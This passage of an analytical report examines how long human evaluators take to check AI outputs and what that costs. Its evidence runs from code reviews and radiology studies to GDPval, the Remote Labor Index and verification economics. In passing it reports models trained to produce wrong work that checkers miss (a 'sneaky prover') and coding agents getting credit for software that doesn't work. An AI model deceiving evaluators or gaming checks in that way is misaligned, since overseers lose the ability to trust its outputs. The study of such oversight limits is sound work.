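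The researchers then compared the two methods on 120 summaries of stories and biomedical articles. With one method, three people each gave the whole summary a score. With the other, three people marked each clause as supported or unsupported, and the summary's score was the share of supported clauses. The standard deviation between people's scores for the same summary, on a 100-point scale, was 14.0 points when they judged it as a whole and 7.8 when they judged it clause by clause. The gap was wider for the stories, where the standard deviations were 18.5 and 6.8 points.

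Some of that gap may not come from the method, because the overall scores for the stories came from an earlier project with different raters. Averaging many yes/no answers also cancels out random slips, so two people can give a summary similar scores while disagreeing about which clauses are false. This part of the work had no gold label, so it measured agreement between raters, not accuracy. Both methods ranked the summarising models in the same order.

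An average is also the wrong measure when one false statement makes the whole output wrong. A 230-word summary has about 24 clauses. If one of them is false, a perfect clause-by-clause evaluator would score the summary 96%, but a proof with one false step in 24 is wrong.

Clause-by-clause judging costs more, so Krishna and colleagues also tested having each person judge only a random half of the clauses. The scores ranked the summaries in much the same order as full checking, with a Kendall's tau of 0.78 to 0.89, where 1 means an identical order. But the standard deviation between people rose by 30 to 40%.

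This saving works best for outputs with many errors. If only one clause is false, someone who checks half of the clauses has a 50% chance of looking at it. The researchers accepted that the method could miss problems in summaries with very few errors, but said that summaries at the time contained many. Newer models presumably make fewer errors per page, so checking only half of the text is now riskier.

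### Errors spread more thinly

Kemerer and Paulk (2009), in *The Impact of Design and Code Reviews on Software Quality*, analysed two sets of programs, one of 371 and one of 246, whose developers had reviewed their own work under a method called the Personal Software Process. The pace of review significantly affected the share of defects found, even after accounting for the developers' ability. Developers who reviewed at the recommended pace of 200 lines an hour or slower found nearly two-thirds of the defects in designs and more than half of those in code.

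So even careful reviewers missed a large share of the defects. We can't tell from these averages whether they would have found the rest at 100 lines an hour. The developers also knew what their own code was supposed to do, while someone reviewing AI-written code has to work that out first. But people may overlook their own mistakes more easily than someone else's.

The size of a change matters as well as the pace. AgileConnection's *The Largest Case Study of Code Reviews—Ever* reports that reviewers found fewer defects per line as the amount of code grew. It recommends reviewing about 200 lines at a time, and at most 400, at less than 500 lines an hour. It attributes the drop to reviewers giving each file less attention when there is more code, because nobody wants to spend weeks on a review. If so, people miss more defects in longer changes because they review them faster. But large changes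 may also contain fewer defects per line, perhaps because more of the code is routine, and we can't separate the two explanations by counting only the defects that reviewers found.

Such limits may need updating as projects change. A December 2007 report compared how NASA's rules of thumb for inspections applied to older and newer projects. *Interim Report on Heuristics about Inspection Parameters* (Shull and Seaman, 2008) describes further analysis to validate and refine that work.

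Suppose an AI system writes two programs, one with 100 lines and one with 2,000, and each has a single defect. An evaluator reading at 200 lines an hour spends 18 seconds on each line. If they find the defect 55% of the time at that pace, and the chance follows the search law from the first section, the chance of finding it after s seconds per line is

1 − exp(−s/22.5)

The table uses the same hypothetical wage as before, $60 an hour.

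| | 100 lines | 2,000 lines |
|---|---|---|
| Time at 200 lines an hour | 30 minutes | 10 hours |
| Cost at that pace | $30 | $600 |
| Chance of finding the defect at that pace | 55% | 55% |
| Chance of finding it in 30 minutes | 55% | 4% |
| Time needed for an 85% chance | 71 minutes | nearly 24 hours |

The last row is a best case, because the search law has a ceiling of 100%. At 200 lines an hour, Wen's programmers would have covered only 33 lines in their ten minutes.

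A long output isn't always harder to judge, though. Suppose the 2,000-line program had one defect in every 100 lines, or 20 in total. An evaluator with 30 minutes would find at least one of them 55% of the time, as often as they would find the single defect in the short program. They could correctly reject the long program after a quick look, despite finding almost none of its defects. Length makes a yes/no verdict harder when the number of errors doesn't grow with it. As models improve and their errors become rarer, evaluators will need more time to find each one, even if the errors are no subtler.

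### A preference for longer answers

Some of the climate ratings suggest that people want more text. Depending on the model, raters said that 52% to 80% of answers gave too little detail and no more than about 2% were too long. Asked whether the name "global warming" had been changed to "climate change", one model answered only "Yes" and scored 2.6 out of 5 for clarity. Another gave the same answer with a paragraph of explanation and scored 4.6.

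These raters may have been right to want more detail. Bulian and colleagues asked the models for only three or four sentences, and GPT-4's critiques often suggested additions. Word counts alone don't explain the complaints. Answers from ChatGPT and from Falcon, an open model, both averaged about 84 words, but raters found too little detail in 80% of ChatGPT's answers and 52% of Falcon's. To measure a preference for length itself, researchers would have to show people the same answer with and without padding.

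Such a preference could do harm without lowering the evaluators' measured accuracy. Suppose an evaluator compares pairs of answers, one right and one wrong, and works out which is right in 60% of pairs. In the rest, they pick the longer one. If the longer answer is right half the time, they are 80% accurate, the same as if they had flipped a coin whenever they were unsure. But when the longer answer is wrong, they are right only 60% of the time. A reward model trained on many judgments can average out the coin flips, but it will learn to score longer answers higher.

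More time would reduce this bias if evaluators rely on length only when they can't tell which answer is right. If they would choose the longer answer even after checking both, more time wouldn't help, and the developer would have to correct for length in the ratings.

### Radiologists at double speed

The code reviewers chose their own pace, so faster reviewers may have differed from slower ones in ways the researchers didn't measure. Sokolovskaya, Shinde and colleagues (2015) avoided this problem by setting the pace themselves. They first measured how quickly five fully qualified radiologists normally reported on CT scans of the abdomen and pelvis. Each radiologist then read 12 scans at their normal speed and another 12 of similar complexity at twice that speed.

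The radiologists made 6 major misses in 60 scans at normal speed and 16 in 60 at double speed. Four of the five did worse when hurried. They were specialists doing familiar work, so the increase came from having less time rather than from a lack of knowledge. The sample is small, and the true increase could be anywhere from 3 to 30 percentage points. In the interview *Increasing Speed Of Radiology Interpretations Increases Interpretation Errors*, Sokolovskaya called for a larger study across several hospitals. According to Radiology Business' *Do faster radiologists make more mistakes?*, two other radiology authors, Muroff and Berlin, warn against generalizing from studies with so few readers and scans.

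Data from only two reading speeds also can't show how accurate the radiologists would be with unlimited time. If lack of time caused every major miss and the search law held, radiologists working at half their normal speed would miss something major in about 1% of scans instead of 10%. If the radiologists would never have recognised the findings they missed at normal speed, the figure would stay at 10%. A third group of scans, read at half speed, would have helped to distinguish these two possibilities.

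Records from ordinary hospital work seem to contradict the experiment, but they are weak evidence against it. AuntMinnieEurope's *Does reporting speed matter when it comes to errors?* describes a comparison of 27 CT scans whose reports contained discrepancies with 27 whose reports didn't. Radiologists spent an average of 25.8 minutes on the reports with discrepancies and 25.0 minutes on the others. Reporting times had a standard deviation of about 16 minutes, so a sample this small could reliably detect only a difference of about 12 minutes or more. Radiologists, like evaluators, probably also slow down on difficult cases, which can hide the benefit of extra time.

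Other records seem to support the experiment, but they can be misleading too. AuntMinnie's *Higher neuro reading volume leads to more diagnostic errors* reports that radiologists read an average of 46.6 exams in shifts with an error and 34.1 in shifts without one. A radiologist who reads more exams in a shift is more likely to make at least one error, even if the pace has no effect on any single exam. If the chance of an error per exam were small and constant, and the number of exams per shift had a standard deviation of about 21, this alone would produce the whole gap.

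Comparing kinds of error is more informative, because a busy shift gives more chances for both. Shifts with errors of perception, where the radiologist didn't notice something, averaged 49.5 exams, while those with errors of interpretation averaged 43.3. Heavy workloads may therefore increase errors of perception more than errors of interpretation. If the same is true of checking AI outputs, most of the errors that hurried evaluators miss would be ones they could easily have recognised.

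### Planted errors and real ones

Journal reviewers can usually spend as long as they like on a manuscript. In 1998 Godlee and colleagues, and in 2008 Schroter and colleagues, planted errors in papers and sent them to reviewers, who had no time limit and still missed most of the errors. The reviewers may have been able to find more, because they decided when to stop, and someone who has already found two serious flaws may see no reason to keep looking.

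Planted errors also get past people who read much shorter texts. Bulian and colleagues wrote 30 questions and answers, each with one deliberate problem, and gave them to three raters. The average rater identified about 59% of the problems without AI help and 71% with it. Without help, all three raters missed the same five problems. If each had missed 41% of the problems independently of the others, they would have missed only about two in common. Some problems were therefore hard for everyone, and adding more raters would help less than the average suggests. Part of the shortfall came from how raters labelled the problems, since in at least one case they gave the answer a low score but picked a different problem from the list.

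People checking AI outputs probably miss more when they go faster, as code reviewers and radiologists did, because there's no obvious reason why they would be different. The exact figures probably don't carry over, because researchers planted the errors in those studies or programmers made them by accident, and neither source was trained to win approval. Wen's trained model and Kirchner's sneaky prover learned to write wrong work that was hard to catch. Anyone checking outputs like these at 200 lines an hour would probably catch fewer than half of the errors.

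Experiments with planted errors can also make checkers look more accurate than they would be in ordinary work. Half of the clauses in the timing test by Krishna and colleagues were false, so people had good reason to keep looking. The researchers also paid by the hour, so nobody lost money by working slowly. An evaluator who has approved 50 outputs in a row and earns a fixed amount for each has less reason to check the next one carefully.

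However, people can check some AI work faster than they can read it. A programmer can run 2,000 lines of code against a good set of tests in seconds, so the checking time depends on how long it takes to write the tests and make sure they cover what the program is supposed to do. A diagnosis from a CT scan can't be tested this way, and neither can an AI-written research report, whose claims the evaluator still has to read and check one by one.

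## How long evaluators take in working evaluations

Some organisations that evaluate AI work in order to measure its quality or use it record how long their evaluators take. These evaluators often have far more time than participants in laboratory experiments, and their tasks are closer to what a developer needs checked. But there is rarely a trusted verdict on a legal memo or a new theorem to compare their judgments with, so we usually can't tell from these records how often the evaluators were right.

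### Nearly two hours to review a day's work

*GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025) compared AI models with professionals in 44 occupations, including lawyers, nurses and engineers. People with an average of 14 years' experience wrote tasks based on their own jobs and completed each one. Other experts in the same occupation then compared unlabelled work by people and models, although some may have recognised a model by its style.

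Professionals estimated that the 220 tasks OpenAI published took them 404 minutes on average, and other experts checked the estimates. Experts took 109 minutes to review a model's version, according to their grading software, which is 27% of the estimated time to do the work.

The true share could be higher or lower. The paper's summary of the same 220 tasks gives an average of 9.5 hours per task, which would make the share 19%. The 109 minutes cover only each expert's first grading of a question, when they still had to learn the reference files and read at least two versions. But the experts only had to decide which version was better. Someone about to send the work to a client would also need to find its errors, which could take longer.

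Patwardhan and colleagues used these times to estimate how much faster an expert could work with a model. In the simplest case, the expert reviews the model's draft and redoes the whole task if the draft isn't good enough. Let H be the time the expert needs for the task, M the model's time, R the review time and w the chance that the draft is good enough. The expected time is

M + R + (1 − w) · H

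For GPT-5, then OpenAI's leading model, M was about 4.5 minutes and w, the share of drafts that experts preferred to the professional's work, was 39%. The expected time is therefore about 360 minutes, which makes the expert only 1.12 times as fast as when working alone. With the older GPT-4o, whose drafts were preferred 12.5% of the time, the expert would have been slower than when working alone.

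Lijo used the same figures to calculate an upper limit on the speed-up. Even if every draft were perfect, the expert would still wait 4.5 minutes for it and review it for 109 minutes, so the speed-up could not exceed 404/113.5, or 3.56. If the model produced its draft instantly, the limit would be 404/109, or about 3.7. A better model can't raise this limit as long as people review every draft for 109 minutes. OpenAI's claim that models could do these tasks roughly 100 times faster than experts is based only on the model's time.

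The limit depends on both measured times. Using the 9.5-hour average would raise it from 3.7 to about 5.2. Halving the review time would double the limit, but the experts would probably miss more errors. Nobody measured what they missed in 109 minutes, so we don't know how much spending that time improves accuracy.

A company could also get past the limit by leaving some drafts unreviewed, which makes sense if the model is almost never wrong, but someone would first have to establish that. By Lijo's method, reviewers would need to check about 300 drafts of the same kind and find no errors to be 95% confident that fewer than 1% are wrong. At 109 minutes each, that is about 545 hours of review.

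### What 71% agreement means

Two experts who graded the same work in GDPval agreed 71% of the time. The researchers scored a verdict as 1 if the expert preferred the model's work, 0 if they preferred the professional's and 0.5 for a tie. Agreement was 1 minus the difference between two scores, so a tie and a preference for the model counted as half agreement. Two people choosing by coin toss would agree 50% of the time.

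OpenAI also built an automated grader on GPT-5, which agreed with the experts 66% of the time. The gap of five points looks small, but it could hide a larger gap in accuracy. Suppose every comparison has a right answer, nobody chooses a tie, and two experts of equal accuracy a make mistakes independently. They agree when both are right or both are wrong, so

a² + (1 − a)² = 0.71

which gives an accuracy of about 82%. A grader that agreed with these experts 66% of the time would be about 75% accurate. Its error rate would be 25%, compared with 18% for the experts.

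Experts' mistakes probably aren't independent, though. GPT-5 lost mainly because of its formatting, while Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1 did especially well on appearance. If two experts both prefer a neat report with a wrong figure in it, they agree but are both wrong, so their real accuracy could be below 82%. They may also disagree about style when neither is wrong.

A second look at some of the verdicts also suggests that many were close calls. Other experts rated the GPT-5 deliverables that had lost to a professional's work and judged the model's version better in 23% of their ratings.

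Agreement was highest for the weakest models, because their work was easier to tell from a professional's. The automated grader agreed less with the experts about the work of OpenAI's more capable models, which Patwardhan and colleagues link to earlier findings that models often favour their own responses. At least by this measure, both kinds of grading became harder to trust as the models improved.

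Agreement also fell sharply on closely matched work in *Does Reasoning Improve Psychological Depth in Large Language Models?* (2026). In an earlier project, readers scored stories by people and by 2023 models. The stories differed a lot in quality, and the readers' agreement was about 0.72 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. When seven students used the same criteria to compare 60 pairs of stories from newer models, their agreement was 0.07.

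The students' median times ranged from 108 to 418 seconds per pair of stories. Each pair contained 800 to 1,200 words, which take three to five minutes to read at a typical speed, so the fastest student probably skimmed. More time might not have increased their agreement much, because careful readers can disagree about which story has more psychological depth.

### Eleven minutes to judge a freelance project

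Evaluators can be much faster when most of the work is bad. In *Remote Labor Index*, Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues (2025) gave AI agents 240 projects that had taken freelancers an average of 28.9 hours, in areas such as architecture, game development and data analysis. Three evaluators compared each agent's work with the freelancer's version and decided by majority whether a reasonable client would accept it.

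The researchers asked evaluators to spend at most 20 minutes on each decision, and the evaluators took 11.4 minutes on average. That is 0.7% of the time the freelancer spent on the project, compared with 27% in GDPval. An evaluator can reject a project after finding one serious flaw, but accepting it takes longer because the evaluator has to check all of it. The best agent succeeded on only 2.5% of projects. About 36% of the agents' deliverables were incomplete and 18% had corrupted files. In one kind of failure, the agent delivered an eight-second video when the client had asked for eight minutes.

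The researchers also left out projects that people can't easily judge in a web browser, such as a website's server-side code. Freelancers had already supplied a good version of each project to compare against. Without that version, an evaluator would first have to work out what good work looks like.

The evaluators agreed 94.4% of the time, more often than the experts in GDPval. This doesn't necessarily mean they were more reliable, because agreement is easy to reach when almost every project fails. Two evaluators who each accepted a random 2.9% of projects would also agree 94.4% of the time, and two who rejected every project without looking would always agree.

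The real evaluators must often have accepted the same work. If three people had each accepted a random 2.9% of projects, a majority would have accepted only about 0.2%, but the actual majorities accepted between 0.8% and 2.5%, depending on the agent. This doesn't prove the evaluators were right, because a convincing but flawed deliverable could have misled all three.

A high agreement rate is also weak evidence of a low false positive rate. The best agent had about six of 240 projects accepted (2.5%). If three of those acceptances were mistakes, overall accuracy would fall by little more than one percentage point, but half of the agent's apparent successes would be false. Mazeika and colleagues audited every accepted deliverable for this reason.

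Agreement was much lower when the evaluators compared two agents' work. They took an average of 17.4 minutes, with a limit of 30. They chose the same verdict out of three 56.9% of the time, compared with 33% by chance, and gave opposite verdicts only 5.9% of the time.

Mazeika and colleagues expect that as AI deliverables become more complex, evaluators will agree less on whether a client would accept them. They suggest that more experienced evaluators and longer evaluations could offset this. The 11-minute figure comes from judging the agents of 2025, most of whose work was obviously unusable, so it is a poor guide to how long judging a stronger agent would take.

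### Code review after output doubled

Software companies have far more records of review than benchmark designers do. To change shared code, a programmer opens a pull request, which a colleague usually reads before the change is merged into the main version. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers at one company and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025, the company's chief technology officer set a goal of doubling merged pull requests per engineer with the help of AI.

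| Measure | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Monthly pull requests per active developer | 21.2 | 44.3 |
| Median lines changed per pull request | 35 | 61 |
| Reviewed by at least one person | 89% | 68% |
| Reviewed with a written comment from a person | 39% | 21% |
| Reviewed by an AI tool | 19% | 84% |
| Merged | 91% | 85% |

Pull requests per developer grew 2.09-fold, and the total grew 3.1-fold because the company also had more developers. The number of reviewers grew only 1.5-fold, so the load per reviewer roughly doubled.

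Reviewers seem to have done about as much careful review as before, spread over more code. The number of pull requests with a human comment grew about 1.7-fold, roughly in line with the number of reviewers. The median reviewer commented on about three pull requests a month throughout, while their approvals without comment roughly doubled. This fits a shortage of time better than a loss of ability, but an approval without comment could also follow a careful reading that found nothing wrong.

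He and colleagues found no sudden drop in quality. They describe the merge rate as essentially flat, although the share of pull requests that never merged rose from 9% to 15%. The share of pull requests that undid an earlier change fell slightly. Developers were no more likely to fix a bug than to add a feature in the two weeks after merging AI-written code.

These results have several possible explanations. The AI reviewers may have caught the defects that people used to catch, or the lost human comments may mostly have concerned style. AI-written changes may also have been safer to begin with, or more defects may have got through that nobody has noticed or traced yet. Pull requests that fix bugs did grow faster than pull requests overall (2.6 times per developer, compared with 1.8 times), but the researchers couldn't tell whether these fixed old code or new AI-written code.

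Revert rates are also an insensitive measure of missed defects. Suppose 10% of changes contain a serious defect, reviews with comments catch 60% of the defects in the changes they cover, and reviews without comments catch none. If the share of changes with comments falls from 39% to 21%, the share merged with a serious defect rises from 7.7% to 8.7%. If developers later revert one in five of these defective changes, reverts would rise only from 1.5% to 1.7% of all changes. Even this pessimistic case would be hard to detect in the company's figures.

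Pull requests spent about 12% longer in review on average once their authors started using AI. This is calendar time, including nights and waits for replies, so it doesn't measure how long reviewers spent reading.

Records from open-source projects have the same weakness. In both *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* (2026) and *How Do AI Coding Agents Contribute to Software Development?* (2026), projects merged AI agents' pull requests faster than people's. That could mean the changes were simpler to check or that people checked them less. In the second study, changes from four of the five agents drew more comments than people's changes did, which suggests that reviewers weren't simply approving them without checking.

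Some projects merge AI-assisted code unread. *On Autopilot?* (2026) found that 79% of merged pull requests written by people with AI had no review or comment from anyone else. *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* found that the typical project merges almost nothing without review. Both findings can be true because the second study first calculates a rate for each project, so a few very active projects can't dominate the total. Projects that skipped reviews seemed to choose by risk, skipping review of 69% of agents' changes to tests but only 25% of their bug fixes.

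The longest series, in *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research*, covers 224 organisations that develop AI or run notable AI projects, with between 54,000 and 162,000 merged pull requests per quarter from early 2024. Human comments per thousand lines fell for all types of pull request, including those with no sign of AI. The researchers take this as a hint that reviewers are paying less attention. The fall could also mean that AI tools now catch problems before a person looks, or that longer changes contain more routine code.

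The same series includes data on "fleet operators", presumably developers who run many coding agents at once. People reviewed about half of these operators' pull requests in early 2024 and under 30% later. Among repositories that stayed active throughout, the later figure was 40%, so part of the apparent decline came from newer repositories joining the data.

A trial by METR, a research organisation that measures AI capabilities, recorded how long developers spent fixing their own code after review, but not how long reviewers took. According to Lijo's analysis of its data, developers spent 14.9 minutes per task on these fixes when they could use AI and 9.7 minutes when they couldn't. The trial had only 16 developers, and the difference could be due to chance. The trial at least suggests a way to study review in practice, since developers who can log the time they spend fixing code could also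 log the time they spend reading it.

### What a formal proof leaves to read

In mathematics, software can fully take over part of the checking. In October 2026, OpenAI released 722 manuscripts covering 372 groups of related results. International Business Times Australia's *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs* reports that the company gave the model roughly 4,000 problems and published the results it judged significant. The average result took about as much computing power as three hours of thinking by ChatGPT Pro, a paid version of the company's chatbot.

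Many of the proofs are also written in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every logical step. Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026) reports that about 42% of the main results have such a proof. A company representative said that about half of the results were released without full verification, according to Fakti's *OpenAI publishes 722 papers on 372 math problems*.

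Once Lean has accepted a proof, nobody has to read its steps, but someone must still check that the formal statement and its definitions mean what mathematicians intended. For example, when Lean subtracts a natural number from a smaller one, the result is 0, so 3 − 5 equals 0. Lean would therefore accept a proof that a − b is never negative for natural numbers a and b, although this is false for ordinary subtraction.

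When a computer checks a long proof with a short statement, the reading can drop from a hundred pages to one or two. But if the statement depends on many new definitions, the reader has to check those as well. Someone also has to judge whether the result is new, credits earlier work and matters. Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI’s AI solving problems* says that mathematicians also want to understand the reasoning well enough to build on it, and a computer check doesn't help them do that.

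Results without a formal proof need a full reading. If the 42% applies to the 372 groups of results, about 216 have no such proof. If each took a specialist one working week to check, one person would need more than four years to check them all. The model took the equivalent of three hours per result on average. Many specialists could share the work, but only a few people may know enough to check any one result.

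Outside checking had only just begun when the first problems appeared. Within a day, OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts because of a sign error in one that also affected the other two, and it revised 14 more. Mint says OpenAI found the error, and Fakti says the company found it in an internal audit, but Infobae credits outside experts. The 17 withdrawn or revised manuscripts make up about 2.4% of the total, but this can't be treated as an error rate because it doesn't show how many of the others anyone had read closely.

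Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, expects most of the results to be correct or fixable, according to Infobae. He also expects some of the proofs to contain errors, possibly serious ones, and is most concerned about the results without a Lean proof.

Poor writing slows reading. In Information Age's *Why OpenAI's latest results left mathematicians in shock* (2026), a mathematician describes a senior colleague who tried to read the manuscript on one of his favourite problems, found it unintelligible, and said that as a journal editor he would have thrown it away. The colleague wasn't willing to find out whether he could check the proof with a month's work, so we don't know if he could have. Roland Bauerschmidt of New York University had a similar reaction to some of the texts, but another mathematician found that the ones he looked at cited other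 authors better.

Even answers that experts prepare carefully can be wrong. In June 2026, Epoch AI, a research institute, published corrections for errors in 42% of the problems in FrontierMath, its benchmark of very difficult maths questions. Some errors may have been in a problem's wording and not affected its answer. But a researcher who used the original answers as gold labels could have marked correct evaluators as wrong, and extra time would not have improved their scores on those questions.

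### Days to grade two research papers

In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) used evaluators who already knew the subject in detail. The researchers took the research questions from two unpublished AI papers and gave each to an agent running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8. The agents had six days, $3,000 of model use and the computing power they needed for experiments. The people who had written the original papers then graded the agents' papers as if for a leading conference.

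They rejected both, with scores of 2 and 1 out of 6. The agents had done all the engineering without help, but they had tested their ideas on small, hand-picked datasets and drawn conclusions the evidence didn't support. A repeat of one experiment with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol gave similar results.

Grading took days, so the researchers studied only two papers. Rejecting bad work can be slow because, although a corrupted file is obvious, an evaluator has to follow a paper's reasoning to see that its conclusion doesn't hold. The agents' writing also slowed the grading. The researchers had already asked the agents to rewrite their drafts because the drafts were so hard to follow, but one author still complained that it was "impossible to quickly distill what is noise and what is important".

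Ordinary peer reviewers spend much less time and often know less about the question. Kirgis and colleagues describe two experiments in which NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, had two committees review the same papers. The committees disagreed on about a quarter of the decisions, and a second run of the process would have rejected about half of the accepted papers. An AI-written paper that gets past such reviewers may be good, or the AI's developer may have submitted many papers and reported only the one that was accepted.

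The original authors also had weaknesses as evaluators. They knew that an AI had written the papers, and they may have preferred their own approach to the question. Kirgis and colleagues accept this but argue that the papers were clearly poor, and they published most of the material so that other experts could judge it.

The agents had also asked AI reviewers for feedback. Their own review tool never recommended acceptance in about 15 rounds of revision, and it raised many of the same criticisms as the human authors. It listed serious problems alongside many minor ones, and the agents responded by adding caveats instead of redoing the research. Because both papers were bad, the researchers couldn't tell whether the tool could identify poor research or would have rejected any paper.

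### Is review taking a growing share of the time?

In GDPval, an expert spent about 24 times as long reviewing a draft as GPT-5 spent writing it. This ratio rises whenever models get faster, even if people check as quickly as before, so it can't show whether work has become harder to judge.

A better measure is review time compared with the time a person would need to do the same work. GDPval and the Remote Labor Index each measured this once, in 2025, on very different kinds of work. The time series on code review count comments and approvals or measure the days until a merge, but not the minutes people spent reading. We therefore can't tell from these sources whether the 27% in GDPval would be higher or lower for the models of late 2026.

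The direction isn't obvious in theory either. In Lijo's search model, κ is the average time it takes to find a defect. If an undetected defect costs c minutes to put right later and a detected one costs R minutes, a reviewer who wants to minimise the total time should check for

V = κ · ln(q/q†), where q† = κ/(c − R)

Here q is the share of drafts with a defect, and q† is the share below which checking isn't worth the time. When q is above q†, q† is also the share of drafts that still have an undetected defect after review. If κ stays the same, better models need less review because q falls. But the remaining errors may be harder to find, so κ may rise.

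Suppose c = 600 and R = 10. An older model makes an error in 10% of drafts, and finding one takes five minutes on average. The reviewer should spend 12.3 minutes on each draft and will miss an error in about 0.8% of drafts. A newer model makes an error in only 5% of drafts, but finding one takes 20 minutes. The reviewer should now spend 7.8 minutes on each draft and will miss an error in 3.4%. Review time falls by more than a third, but four times as many errors get through. A company that tracked only review time would think reviewing had become easier.

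## What developers pay for judgments and what they use instead

A developer who buys judgments faces much the same trade-off as the reviewer in Lijo's model, because each extra minute of checking adds less accuracy than the last but costs just as much. Suppose a correct judgment is worth v dollars to the developer, a wrong one is worth nothing, and a minute of an evaluator's time costs w dollars. On the time–accuracy curve, the best number of minutes to buy per output is

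t* = τ · ln(v(c − 0.5)/(wτ))

Beyond t*, an extra minute costs more than the accuracy it adds is worth. Putting t* into the curve gives the accuracy the developer ends up with:

a(t*) = c − wτ/v

The table applies this to the three invented outputs from the first section, at $1 a minute.

| Output | Ceiling | τ | Minutes bought if v = $50 | Accuracy | Minutes bought if v = $200 | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
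| A | 95% | 5 min | 7.5 | 85% | 14.5 | 92.5% |
| B | 95% | 20 min | 2.4 | 55% | 30 | 85% |
| C | 64% | 5 min | 1.7 | 54% | 8.6 | 61.5% |

When a correct judgment is worth $50, moving from outputs like A to outputs like B cuts accuracy from 85% to 55%, although the evaluators' maximum accuracy is still 95%. Keeping accuracy at 85% would cost $30 per output, but the judgment would be worth only $17.50 more than a coin flip. If τ rose to 22.5 minutes, the developer would do best to buy no checking.

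The developer pays for about two minutes of checking and gets about 55% accuracy on both B and C, so it can't distinguish B from C from its own records or from a study with a three-minute limit.

Accuracy may rise in a jump. If a programmer learns nothing for 40 minutes and then becomes 95% sure, the developer has to buy all 40 minutes or none. At $1 a minute, they are worth buying when v is $100 but not when it is $50. *Delegation and Verification Under AI* (2026) describes similar jumps in a model of a worker who decides whether to hand a task to AI and how hard to check the result. In the model, a small change in the worker's or the AI's ability can switch the worker from checking carefully to not checking at all, which a manager might mistake for a collapse in skill.

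### Work that nobody can afford to check

Catalini and colleagues build a model of the whole economy around a similar choice. In the model, companies use AI for a task if it costs less than a person's wage. They have someone verify the result only if checking costs less than a budget B, the most they would pay for safety or the value of the task itself.

| | Checking costs less than B | Checking costs more than B |
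|---|---|---|
| AI is cheaper than a person | "Safe industrial zone": AI does the work and people check it | "Runaway risk zone": AI does the work and nobody checks it |
| A person is cheaper than AI | "Human artisan zone" | "Pure tacit zone" |

The cost of checking a task is

c_H = w(S) · t_fb / S

Here S is the checker's experience, w(S) is the wage for that experience, and t_fb is the time until the true outcome is known, which could be milliseconds for a compiler error or years for an investment. t_fb is separate from τ, the number of minutes spent checking. Catalini and colleagues treat a long wait as costly because whoever approved the work remains responsible for it until the outcome is known.

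More experienced checkers lower the cost of each check only if their speed rises faster than their hourly pay. A checker with twice the experience needs half the time, but if they charge three times as much per hour, each check costs 50% more.

Catalini and colleagues treat the total amount of human time as fixed and divide it among work that machines can measure and take over, work that machines can't (including checking), education and practice. Because computing power can keep growing while human time can't, they expect AI to take on new tasks faster than people have time to check them.

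They also assume that people gain the experience to check work by doing it, and that this experience fades. If practice stopped entirely and experience faded by 5% a year, it would halve in about 14 years, and the same check would cost twice as much at the same wage. If AI takes over routine work, beginners lose their training, which Catalini calls the "missing junior loop" in Murray's *Seeing real value from AI depends on being able to verify*. Murray also reports that research cited in the paper found employment among younger workers in AI-exposed roles had fallen by around 16%.

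The model mostly supports the view that correct judgments have become more expensive. Catalini and colleagues write that "the binding constraint is not comprehension but verification bandwidth", because someone who can judge one AI agent's work well may have no time to judge a hundred. In the formula, anyone with some experience can check anything at some price. But the price also rises if experience fades and people become less able to judge, and the formula can't separate this cause from a lack of time.

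The forecast that checking will fall behind depends partly on what counts as verification. Catalini and colleagues count an automated check, such as a test that a computer runs, as execution instead. In their model, a company that replaced hours of reading with good tests would do less human verification, even if it caught more errors.

Checking costs may also be less fixed than the model suggests. *Epistemic Infrastructures of Science in AI Era Should Rebalance Costs* argues that how an author presents a result affects how much work each reader has to do. Extra care that saved 50 readers ten minutes each would save more than eight hours in total. Kirchner's contractors also judged solutions faster after the AI model had trained to write for a weaker checker. Catalini and colleagues accept that better tools could lower the cost of checking, but don't expect this without deliberate investment.

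*AI Misalignment and the Limits of Market Discipline* (2026) presents another economic model, in which company owners can pay for verification, such as hidden tests that stop a coding agent from getting credit for software that doesn't do what the company needs. Owners in this model don't necessarily buy too little verification. When companies share no common risk, society would even be better off if they made a small, coordinated cut in verification. But society would also gain if companies moved a little spending from AI capacity to verification. Companies in the model may therefore buy about enough checking for the AI they have, but too much AI.

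### Twice the task, twice the effort

Liang (2026), in *The Novelty Bottleneck*, argues that human effort grows in proportion to the size of the task, however good the AI is. He treats a task as a series of E decisions. A share ν (nu) of them are novel, meaning the AI can't predict what the person wants. The total human effort is

H = (ν + c_v + c_c + c_d) · E

where c_v, c_c and c_d are the effort per decision that goes into checking the output, correcting errors and splitting the task into parts. A better AI shrinks these numbers, but twice as many decisions still need twice the effort. The effort stops growing only if all four numbers are zero.

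Liang then ran simulations that left out the effort of splitting the task. His settings give the following average effort per decision, where one unit is the effort of explaining one novel decision to the AI.

| Setting | Novel decisions | Explaining | Checking | Correcting | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low novelty | 10% | 0.10 | 0.05 | 0.23 | 0.38 |
| Medium novelty | 30% | 0.30 | 0.05 | 0.49 | 0.84 |
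| High novelty | 80% | 0.80 | 0.05 | 1.14 | 1.99 |
| Medium novelty, more capable AI | 30% | 0.30 | 0.02 | 0.04 | 0.36 |

Liang admits that the proportional growth is "essentially bookkeeping", since he assumes each decision takes a fixed amount of effort. He also assumes that novel decisions take no longer to check than routine ones, and that people find and correct every error the AI leaves. In his simulations, novel decisions therefore take more effort to explain and correct but not to check, so they can't show whether people get worse at checking unfamiliar work.

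For single outputs, the evidence fits the proportional rule, that checking time grows in proportion to length, fairly well. People checking clauses in a long summary needed some time to learn the source and then a roughly steady amount for each clause. Liang lists exceptions, including computer-checked proofs, which can make checking time almost independent of length, and an AI that learns what the person wants during the task.

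The rule doesn't hold when a company only needs to know how often its AI is wrong. The 300 or so error-free checks in Lijo's method are enough whether the company produces ten thousand drafts or a million. But they don't show whether any particular unread draft is right.

### What developers spend on people

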